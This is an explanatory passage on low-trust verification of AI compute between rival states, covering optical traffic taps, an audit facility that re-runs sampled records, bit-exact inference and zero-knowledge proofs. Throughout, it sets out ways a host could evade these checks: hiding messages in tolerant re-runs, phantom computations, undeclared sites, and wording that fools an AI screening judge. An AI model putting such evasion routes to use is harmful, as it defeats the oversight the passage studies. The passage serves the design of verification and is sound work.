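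Within one country, a regulator that trusts the chipmaker may reasonably accept these risks in return for quick and private checks. Rival states would need more confidence in today's trusted processors than either side can obtain. Separate taps and sensors require less trust, since they can be simple and need not come from the company that made the AI chips.

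## Network taps that only commit to traffic, 2026

A data centre that serves an AI model receives questions and sends back answers, mostly over optical fibre. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every cable that carries this traffic. The gateway hashes the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifying party, while the host keeps the traffic itself. The verifying party can later pick some of the hashes and ask the host to account for the data behind them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits this gateway into a complete plan for two rival states, including the facility where the host opens the chosen records.

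The taps in this plan collect far more data than a power meter would. Cankaya expects agreements to contain rules such as bans on unapproved models or on using AI for covert influence campaigns. Coarse readings are of little use for checking compliance with such rules, so the taps have to capture enough to identify every piece of work the chips do.

### One request, from the cable to a hash

Suppose a customer asks the model to summarise a contract. The request arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that server, where the text is readable. If the host also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the host has to store the keys. The model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and in the simplest case the data centre sends each token in a separate packet, so the customer can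 watch the answer appear.

The gateway also has to stop the host from hiding messages in the packets. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute to overwrite details that the sender could otherwise choose, and it evens out the packets' timing. Cankaya and colleagues call this part an active warden, a term that goes back to Simmons's puzzle about two prisoners.

The tap hashes the packets in groups without interpreting their contents. Cankaya wants the tap's logic fixed in circuits, with no software that anyone could update or attack. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token one. If the contract summary is the 120-token answer, the first hash covers all of it plus the first 30 tokens of somebody else's answer, and the next hash starts at that answer's 31st token. The tap's design is public, so the host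 can work out these boundaries. The host keeps a table of which questions and answers went into each hash.

The size of the groups is a compromise between easy checking and secrecy. Checking a single hash for a whole month would mean repeating a month of work. But if every token had its own hash, the verifying party could guess the customer's answer as easily as a plainly hashed meter reading, since the model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. The design relies on the length of the groups to prevent this, rather than mixing a random number into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, so groups of 100 packets are safely too long to guess. Length doesn't hide the transfer of a file that the verifying party already has, such as a published model, but the host may not mind revealing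 that it downloaded one.

The host can also publish a rough list of what the hashes stand for, such as one range for an answer and the next for a file download. The verifying party can use the list to choose what to check without having to believe it, and a false label will be exposed if the host has to open that record.

### Glass in place of a trusted chip

To hash the traffic, a device has to read it, including customers' private data and the host's trade secrets. The host will worry that a device supplied by the verifying party sends out more than hashes, and the verifying party will worry that a device supplied by the host produces false ones. The gateway avoids this problem by using optical splitters, which divide the light in one fibre between two. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics. Inspectors can examine these splitters under a microscope or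 take randomly chosen ones to a laboratory.

The verifying party supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. The host has its own record of the traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them with that copy. If the processor sent part of the contract in place of a hash, the host would notice.

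Light can carry more than the agreed bits, for example through small variations in timing. The host therefore adds its own relay, which reads the hashes and sends them on as a fresh signal. Because the host could use this relay to change the hashes, another splitter after it returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifying party's processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor. Simmons's chain of signing devices had the same property, since each state relied only on the device it had built. Both sides still have to trust the optical parts, the route of the cables and the enclosures around them. This looks like a good trade-off, because people know how to check a cable's route, though the work is tedious, while nobody has a reliable way to show that a finished chip contains no backdoor.

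The host could drop hashes on their way to the verifying party, which is one reason for the taps to sign what they send. Cankaya suggests signing running summaries of all the hashes so far, which would reveal a missing one. Cankaya leaves open how to send an alarm securely when two devices disagree and one side may want to suppress it.

### Opening a record

Weeks later, the verifying party happens to pick the hash that covers the contract summary. Its challenge enters an audit facility inside the host's data centre through a one-way fibre. The host looks up the hash in its table and delivers the 150 packets, the two customers' questions, the model's weights and the settings it used. None of this leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

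The facility contains at least three small groups of computers, with hardware and software from different sources. The host trusts one group, the verifying party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters feed every group the same inputs. Each group hashes the packets and compares the result with the tap's hash. It then runs the model again on both questions to check whether the model produces the same tokens. Finally, it runs the agreed screening software, which might check that the model is on an approved list and that the answer serves no forbidden purpose.

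If the groups agree, both sides receive a short result through the same arrangement of relay and splitters that the taps use, and the verifying party never reads the contract. The result may be only the hash that the verifying party asked about if nothing is wrong, or the hashes of the suspicious data if something is.

A host that cannot produce data matching the hash has failed the check. Other failures are harder to interpret. If the re-run gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the model, its records may be missing a setting, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the groups of computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility and people have to find the cause.

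As with archived meter readings, the verifying party can come back to the same hash years later with better software. The host therefore has to keep old weights and software along with the traffic.

Screening for forbidden uses takes judgement, and Cankaya expects AI models to supply some of it. In one protocol Cankaya mentions, a model reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much each answer can reveal. However, the files may contain text written to mislead the model. The groups of computers would also have to run the model identically, or they would produce different verdicts.

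Keeping the taps simple moves the complexity into this facility, where computers have to reassemble files from packets, run large AI models and execute screening programs that nobody has written yet. Cankaya acknowledges that this gives attackers a larger target than the taps do. The host also risks more here because the verifying party's own programmable machines work on the host's model weights, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A machine could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the parties would need to agree on how many failures they will tolerate.

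Still, the facility might fill only three server racks, which guards can watch closely. It handles a small sample of the records and doesn't have to serve customers quickly. Cankaya prefers it to the trusted execution environments in commercial chips because those depend on one manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the facility if they become efficient enough.

Each side may also doubt its own fast AI chips, which are too complicated to examine fully. Cankaya suggests using a small, simple device to compare the fast chip's answer with the one the host claims to have produced. The device gives the chip the question but withholds the claimed answer. A compromised chip then cannot copy that answer, and the practical way for it to produce a match is to do the calculation. TrustGuard, an earlier design that also puts a simple checker in front of an untrusted processor, needed only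 3,543 lines of hardware code for the checker.

### What 300 checks can show

If 1% of the host's records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, by the sampling formula from the first section. The table shows Cankaya's results for other numbers of checks.

| Random checks | Chance of a hit if 1% are false | Chance of a hit if 0.1% are false |
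|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

These chances are the same for clusters of any size, but a given percentage hides more work in a larger cluster. If each record represents the same amount of computation, 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster is the output of 1,000 chips. The verifier needs 3,000 checks to have the same 95% chance of catching a host that misuses only 100 chips.

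The calculation also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If the screening software detects only half of the false records it checks, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

Repeated checks make it much easier for the verifying party to catch cheating. With 300 checks a day, a host that falsifies 1% of its records has less than one chance in a billion of going undetected for a week. A host that falsifies 0.1% still has about a 12% chance, so small-scale cheating takes longer to find.

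Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to go undetected. Cheating isn't worthwhile for such a host when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. This is a reasonable model of a state that values the agreement. It fits less well if a state believes that a few weeks of secret work would give it a decisive lead, because it might then accept near-certain detection.

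Accidental failures also add up for honest hosts. If one check in a thousand fails by accident, 300 checks a day will raise at least one false alarm on about one day in four. More checks would mean more false alarms unless the error rate also fell. The verifying party would wreck the agreement by treating every failed check as a violation, but dismissing failures would let a cheating host pass off real violations as malfunctions. Cankaya wants long testing beforehand to learn what typical errors look like, and an agreed series of steps that ends in a clear finding of error or malice. Those steps have yet to be worked out.

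### Why the re-run has to match exactly

If the re-run only has to come close to the original answer, a host could choose among the acceptable answers so that its choices carry a hidden message, much as a signing device can choose among several valid signatures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that with a tolerant checking method, the host of a 200,000-chip cluster could in the worst case smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak that the gateway doesn't prevent.

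Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 becomes 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 becomes 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip and the software.

Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the order of addition is usually fixed, even though it looks random. Under the same conditions, the same model with the same input gave results that were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

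For an exact re-run, the host has to log:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights of the model
- how it divided the model among the chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last item changes constantly while a model serves customers, and recording it usually takes one whole number per step. It matters because the software splits its sums differently depending on the number of requests. The host also has to record the random seeds used to choose between likely tokens.

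The rounding can help the verifying party detect undeclared requests. If a host adds one to a batch of declared requests, the last digits of the other results will often change. This check is not fully dependable, because in Cankaya's tests some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same results, and for long inputs the differences could vanish.

Once the auditors have the log, they don't need the host's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion weights, the program reproduced the chips' results exactly. One test compared 71 million intermediate values and found no difference.

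Imitation is slow, but sampling keeps the work small. Cankaya considers 3,200 exchanges a day of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and imitation would raise this to 30 or more. The figure could be much higher, because Cankaya has not optimised the program and the expert Baker and colleagues interviewed expected a far larger overhead.

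Training is harder to repeat than answering questions, because it uses more of the routines whose order can vary. Cankaya's program does not cover training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much forcing a fixed order slows training. They trained a language model with seven billion weights on eight H100 chips. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. For a training run that costs $100 million, the same percentages would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million.

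That would be tolerable for an agreement between major powers, but it was measured on a single machine with a small model. Large runs often split each layer of a model across the chips in one machine, and the chips must then constantly combine their results. Existing methods for doing this in a fixed order reduce the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a special routine to avoid this slowdown, and they expect the slowdown to affect total training time much less than these figures suggest.

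### What a tap at the boundary cannot see

The tap records what enters and leaves a cluster, so it does not reveal work whose results stay inside. A host could secretly train a forbidden model there. The tap would make it hard to get the model out, but even a short signal about what the model had found might be useful.

Cankaya therefore also accounts for the chips' time. If re-running the declared work shows that it would have kept the chips fully busy, they had no capacity left for anything else. To leave no room for a hidden model, the verifying party could also fill a machine's memory with random data. It would then ask for the values at random positions, allowing too little time to fetch them from another machine. Cankaya estimates that clearing a whole group of machines this way takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. The engineering company Amodo Design has run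 early experiments with this method.

Taps inside the cluster would show more of a training run than taps at its boundary. The machines have to exchange data at every step, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would count the exchanges and compare the total with the number of steps the host declared. These taps still miss the traffic between chips in the same machine, and they have to handle far more data than boundary taps. Amodo Design is testing whether simple splitters work at these data rates.

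Hidden information can still come in, because customers send text, pictures and video that can contain almost anything. Cankaya and colleagues leave incoming traffic unrestricted for now.

The plan works only if no data can leave except through the tapped cables. Guards and cameras would have to watch who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors would have to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check the cabling and the optical parts. Cankaya and colleagues treat all this as a requirement but do not say how to meet it. The requirement is demanding because the host owns the building and employs the staff.

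Taps also reveal nothing about a data centre the verifying party doesn't know about. A state could pass every check at ten declared sites and do its forbidden work at an eleventh. Finding such sites takes other methods, such as tracking chip sales.

Storage is a smaller problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would need to store 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifying party would need only about 1.3 petabytes for its hashes if each covered 150 packets. Better packaging and compression could greatly reduce the host's share.

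These figures count only the answers to customers. Software updates, maintenance sessions and file transfers use the same cables, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question. Some of this traffic, such as chip temperature readings, cannot be reproduced by re-running anything. The parties would need rules on how much of such traffic may leave.

### What exists so far

Cankaya and colleagues published the design in April 2026, having tested the gateway only as a Python simulation. It handled about 39 megabits a second, while their example cluster would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. Most of the parts already exist in faster forms. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden channels at high speed, but it runs on a reprogrammable chip, and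 Cankaya wants the logic fixed in circuits. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a configurable chip costing about $4,000 could do the hashing for the whole example cluster at full speed, using 13% of the chip's circuits.

They expect a small team to need a few months to build a working demonstration, which could be as small as one AI server, one gateway and one audit server. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first version along these lines. The participants discussed whether to build the taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or from configurable chips, which are more secure. The field was short of money and engineers.

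*Plan A*, a broad policy plan for advanced AI, calls for equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models. It describes some of this work as under way and the rest as still to do. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that such verification can be made reliable against a determined state, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. It also argues that detection within days may be too slow if AI is rapidly improving itself, since a cheating state could have finished by then or copied its model elsewhere.

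The objection about speed is hard to answer by improving the taps, because they already record traffic as it passes. Somebody still has to re-run the samples, rule out a malfunction and decide what to do, and faster audits would shorten only part of that process. An automatic shutdown would be quicker, but it would carry the same danger as the locks proposed for AI chips.

The taps are fairly well placed to resist AI-assisted attacks, because fixed circuits that only hash offer little to exploit. The audit facility has much more software in which an attacker could look for flaws, and the attacker can practise on a replica before trying anything on the real facility. Cankaya's defence is that an attack would have to fool several different systems at once, every time, without leaving a trace. Only hostile testing can show whether three groups of computers can be different enough to make an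 attack that difficult, and such testing can't begin until there is a working facility.

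## The cost of proving AI computations, 2022 to 2026

Cankaya's audit facility needs racks of computers that hold the host's model, and both sides must watch them. The facility would be unnecessary if the host could prove on its own machines that its AI work followed the rules. Until late 2026, such proofs looked infeasible for large models. That November, two groups presented proofs, each made on a single chip, for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. Both groups' proofs cover running a finished model. Proving that a large training run followed the rules is harder, and so far there is only a plan for it.

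### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion weights

In the early 2020s researchers could prove the computations of small networks, such as those that recognise images. Language models are much larger. A system called ZKML needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024 zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over a text of 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. VeriLoRA extended such proofs to a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights to a finished model and training only those. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving a single step for a model of the same size takes about 250 seconds on an A100. At that rate, a thousand steps would take almost three days.

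As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The same month, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computations of Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion weights for each token.

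| System | Model | What was timed | Chip | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One text of 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | A100 | About 250 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion in use | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | One text of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
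| Sable | 32 billion | One text of 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 seconds |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, after adjusting for model size and text length. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable, unlike zkLLM, does not hide the data. FlashProve hides the data and is about as fast as Sable per weight in use. But its default proof checks only the choice of one token at the end of the text, and an optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable proves every token the model wrote and that the reply stopped where it should have.

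Some published times are not measurements of a whole model. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured complete layers only at small sizes and extrapolated to GPT-2.

### Where the time goes

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime, as in the electricity bill with the prime 107. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433. It fits in 32 bits, which makes the arithmetic fast, but a model's intermediate results come close to it. Adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give about 537 million. If a total passed the prime, only its remainder would be kept, and a cheating host could pass off the remainder as the true total, or the reverse. Sable therefore has to prove that every total stays within bounds. zkLLM uses a prime so large that no intermediate result can reach it, but each multiplication then takes many machine operations.

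Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and the products take little computation to check. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the host claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Applying them to *B* gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 23. Applying those results to *A* gives 1 × 17 + 2 × 23 = 63 and 3 × 17 + 4 × 23 = 143. Applying 1 and 2 directly to *C* also gives 63 and 143, so the product passes. If the host had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145 and the product would have failed.

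For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix product with about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing it. zkLLM and Sable use a related method.

The steps between the multiplications are harder to prove because they use exponentials, divisions and rounding, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The prover instead shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table. Sable's table has 67 million rows, and a text of 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion lookups, about 26 million per token. Some of these lookups only confirm that a number is within its bounds.

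The prover also has to commit to the intermediate results. For 16,384 tokens there are about 600 billion, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, while the chip has 96 gigabytes of memory. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates what it can't store. Long texts take disproportionately more work to prove because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four texts of 4,096 tokens each, and a text twice as long didn't fit on the chip.

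A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers, or about 90 times as long as standard software takes to run an 8-bit version of the model. Pogorelec reports a ratio of 72 to 94 for FlashProve. A host that proved all its work would need dozens of proving chips for every chip doing that work.

Proving only a sample of exchanges takes much less computation. Solberg puts FlashProve's proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token. At that rate, proving the 3,200 exchanges a day in Cankaya's example audit would occupy about 12 H100 chips. The true number would probably be higher, since those exchanges are longer than the texts in FlashProve's tests, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could spare several times as many.

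Methods with weaker guarantees need even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a host that commits to all the intermediate results and then opens a few at random. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, each opening reveals some of the weights. *Maverick* (2026) lets a customer check replies as they arrive, with no extra work for the server. A treaty's verifying party would probably have to handle customers' conversations to use this method.

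### A proof about a slightly different model

AI chips normally run these models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding breaks the matrix test above. The two ways of calculating 63 and 143 would round differently, so a correctly computed product would fail the test. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model into a whole-number version in which every rounding step is fixed, and prove what that version computes.

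The whole-number version of a model often chooses a different next token from the original, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different token at 13.7% of positions, though its score on a broad set of exam questions fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two collections of text.

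If a host serves the original model and a tap commits to its answers, the host could not prove many of those answers with either system, because the whole-number version would have produced different text. Without the tap, the host could serve customers with one model and prove the work of another. For the proofs to be meaningful, a treaty would have to require the host to serve the whole-number version. That seems acceptable for finished models. Sable comes with software for serving the whole-number version. For one user, it generates text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the same model. For 32 users, it runs at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed, and it is slower to read long questions.

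*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by contrast, leaves the serving software unchanged. One such proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of chip time. The paper also reports how often honest results fail the check, which suggests that the check allows some tolerance. A tolerance would let a host hide messages in its choice of answer, which exact re-runs are meant to prevent.

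Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept whole-number arithmetic in place of floating-point for proofs about finished models, but not for proofs about training, where the verifying party wants to know what the chips actually did. They note that no leading model trains entirely in 8-bit whole numbers. Either a host would have to change how it trains, or someone would have to prove floating-point arithmetic as the chips perform it.

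### Proving a training run from samples

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by roughly 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that this estimate applies only to proving the whole run, and proposed that the host prove small random parts of the floating-point work instead. Their estimates assume a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and 126 layers, and a $100 million training budget.

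1. Before training, the host publishes a hash that commits it to the training data, the starting weights and a description of one training step. The description includes the order of the data and the random seeds. The verifying party then picks random examples from the data, and the host performs one complete step on them and proves that it followed the description.
2. During training, the verifying party's taps hash the traffic between machines.
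3. At every step, the host's chips hash six intermediate results in each layer, about 35 gigabytes of data in all. The host publishes these hashes in a chain, each linked to the one before.
4. The verifying party signs the end of the chain, after which the host can no longer alter it. Only then does the verifying party reveal its random challenge, which names a step, one of the results and certain entries within that result.
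5. The host loads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the work on ordinary chips, and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the inputs. If the result travelled between machines, the host also proves that it matches the tap's hash.

In the last step, the work is repeated outside the proof, and the proof covers only the randomly chosen entries. One multiplication in this model produces a matrix of about 34 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. Reproducing the chip's rounding takes roughly 90 equations for each product added, so proving the whole matrix would take about 50 trillion equations, while proving 4,605 random entries takes about 7 billion.

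If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that all 4,605 checks miss them is about 1 in 10²⁰. But if only one entry in 100,000 is false, that chance is about 95%. It is an open question whether so small a change could be useful to a cheating host.

Proving a single operation would take 1,024 chips about 20 seconds and cost $12. Proving a complete training step would take the same chips seven hours and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs of one to six layers, and 10 proofs of complete steps. This would cost about $326,000, a third of one percent of the training budget.

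The slowdown of the training itself matters more. The table shows where the estimate of 2% to 10% comes from.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, then applied to 405 billion |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for software that still needs optimising; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
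| Equations per product added | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed per chip | 1 million equations a second | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| Total slowdown or extra cost of training | About 2–10% | Projected from the figures above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The comparison with Baker and colleagues' 500,000-fold figure is therefore not like for like. Most of the saving comes from leaving nearly all of the run unproved, so the low overhead depends on the hashes, the taps and the sampling. Of the large items in the table, only the overhead of repeatability has been measured.

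### What nobody has built yet

Training uses backpropagation to calculate how to change each weight. No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems. Their target is a model with only one million weights, and they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives times for proofs about training models with up to 13 billion weights, but these are sums of times measured for separate operations on artificial data.

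Someone also has to match the taps' records to the training. When machines combine their results, much of the traffic on the cables is partial sums, and the communication software's settings determine how the bytes are arranged. That software would need a fixed, published format, which its maker could provide or others could add in a modified version.

Repeatable training needs better software too. Part of backpropagation runs 23% to 82% slower in its repeatable form, which is the main reason the overall slowdown grows with text length.

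Faulty chips make it harder to tell malfunctions from cheating. Chips at large operators make roughly one unnoticed calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors.

The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token. These are increasingly important to leading models, so a working version of the June design would still miss much of what the parties to a treaty would want to check.

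### Phantom computations

A valid proof shows that a computation followed the rules, but not that the host's chips were used for it. The host produces all the hashes of data, weights and intermediate results. It could therefore train a forbidden model on most of its chips while a small group produced the record of a permitted run, including saved weights and valid proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such work phantom computations. A better proof system would not help, because every statement the host proved would be true.

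The taps tie the record to the machines. If the real run differs from the declared one, repeating the declared steps will not reproduce the traffic on the cables, and the count of exchanges will reveal any extra steps. If the host uses twice as much data as it committed to, about half of its steps will contain undeclared examples. Each random check of a step's input then has an even chance of finding some, and seven checks have a 99% chance. Checking only the total amount of computation might cost as little as $15,000 to $25,000.

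For clusters without such taps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a stopgap in which programmable network cards do the hashing and sign the results. The verifying party would have to trust the cards' maker and software.

Proofs about finished models also need an independent record. Anthropic describes a customer who wants to know which model answered. The customer knows the exchange took place, having sent the question and received the answer. A treaty's verifying party sees neither, so the host could prove thousands of harmless exchanges that no customer ever had. A tap's commitments let the verifying party choose which exchanges the host must prove.

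### Hiding the design of the model

The equations in a proof usually follow the structure of the model, so whoever checks the proof learns the number and size of the model's layers. Baker and colleagues listed this loss of secrecy as a drawback of proving training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead use equations for a general-purpose processor, similar to SP1 Hypercube, with added components for floating-point arithmetic. The processor runs a public checking program, which reads the description of the model as hidden data. The verifying party sees only the hash of that description, and the same program works for any model that can be described this way.

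Some information still leaks. The length of the hash chain shows the number of layers, and the amount of stored data gives a rough idea of the model's size. The volume of traffic at the taps probably would too.

The systems from November offer different degrees of secrecy. Song hides the weights and any hidden instructions, but it fixes the model's coarse dimensions and leaves hiding the architecture for later. FlashProve's commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the host has to make a new one to keep the weights secret. About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. A state that wanted to protect an unreleased model could not use Sable in its present form.

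### Rules that a program can decide

A rule suits a proof if a program can check it using data the host has committed to. A limit on total computation is the clearest example. Each proof of a training step uses one addition to update the running total of operations and one comparison to confirm that the total is still below the limit. The host can also prove that its description of the run includes no reinforcement learning.

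To enforce an approved-model rule, the parties keep a list of hashes that commit to the permitted models, and the host proves that the weights behind an answer match one of them. FlashProve and Sable can already supply the main part of this proof. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that such checks could support a global pause on training, while checks on training itself would be technically harder but would let some training continue. Lui advises against putting most of the effort into verifying finished models alone. The measured results so far favour starting with finished models, since proofs exist for them but not for large training runs.

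The host can prove that it followed rules about permitted data if the parties can list that data. It can show that the examples in a training step belong to the dataset it committed to, and *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a model's training used authorised datasets without revealing what is in them. Compliance with a ban on dangerous material is harder to prove. The host could prove that a public classifier flagged less than 1% of a random sample, but it could have used that classifier beforehand to reword forbidden texts until they passed.

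Other rules need judgement, such as a ban on covert influence campaigns or on releasing models that are too dangerous. If an AI model acted as judge, as in Cankaya's plan, the host could prove the model's verdict with another proof of the same kind. That proof would not show that the verdict was correct, and a host that could run the same model in private would have plenty of time to find wording that made it wrongly output "permitted".
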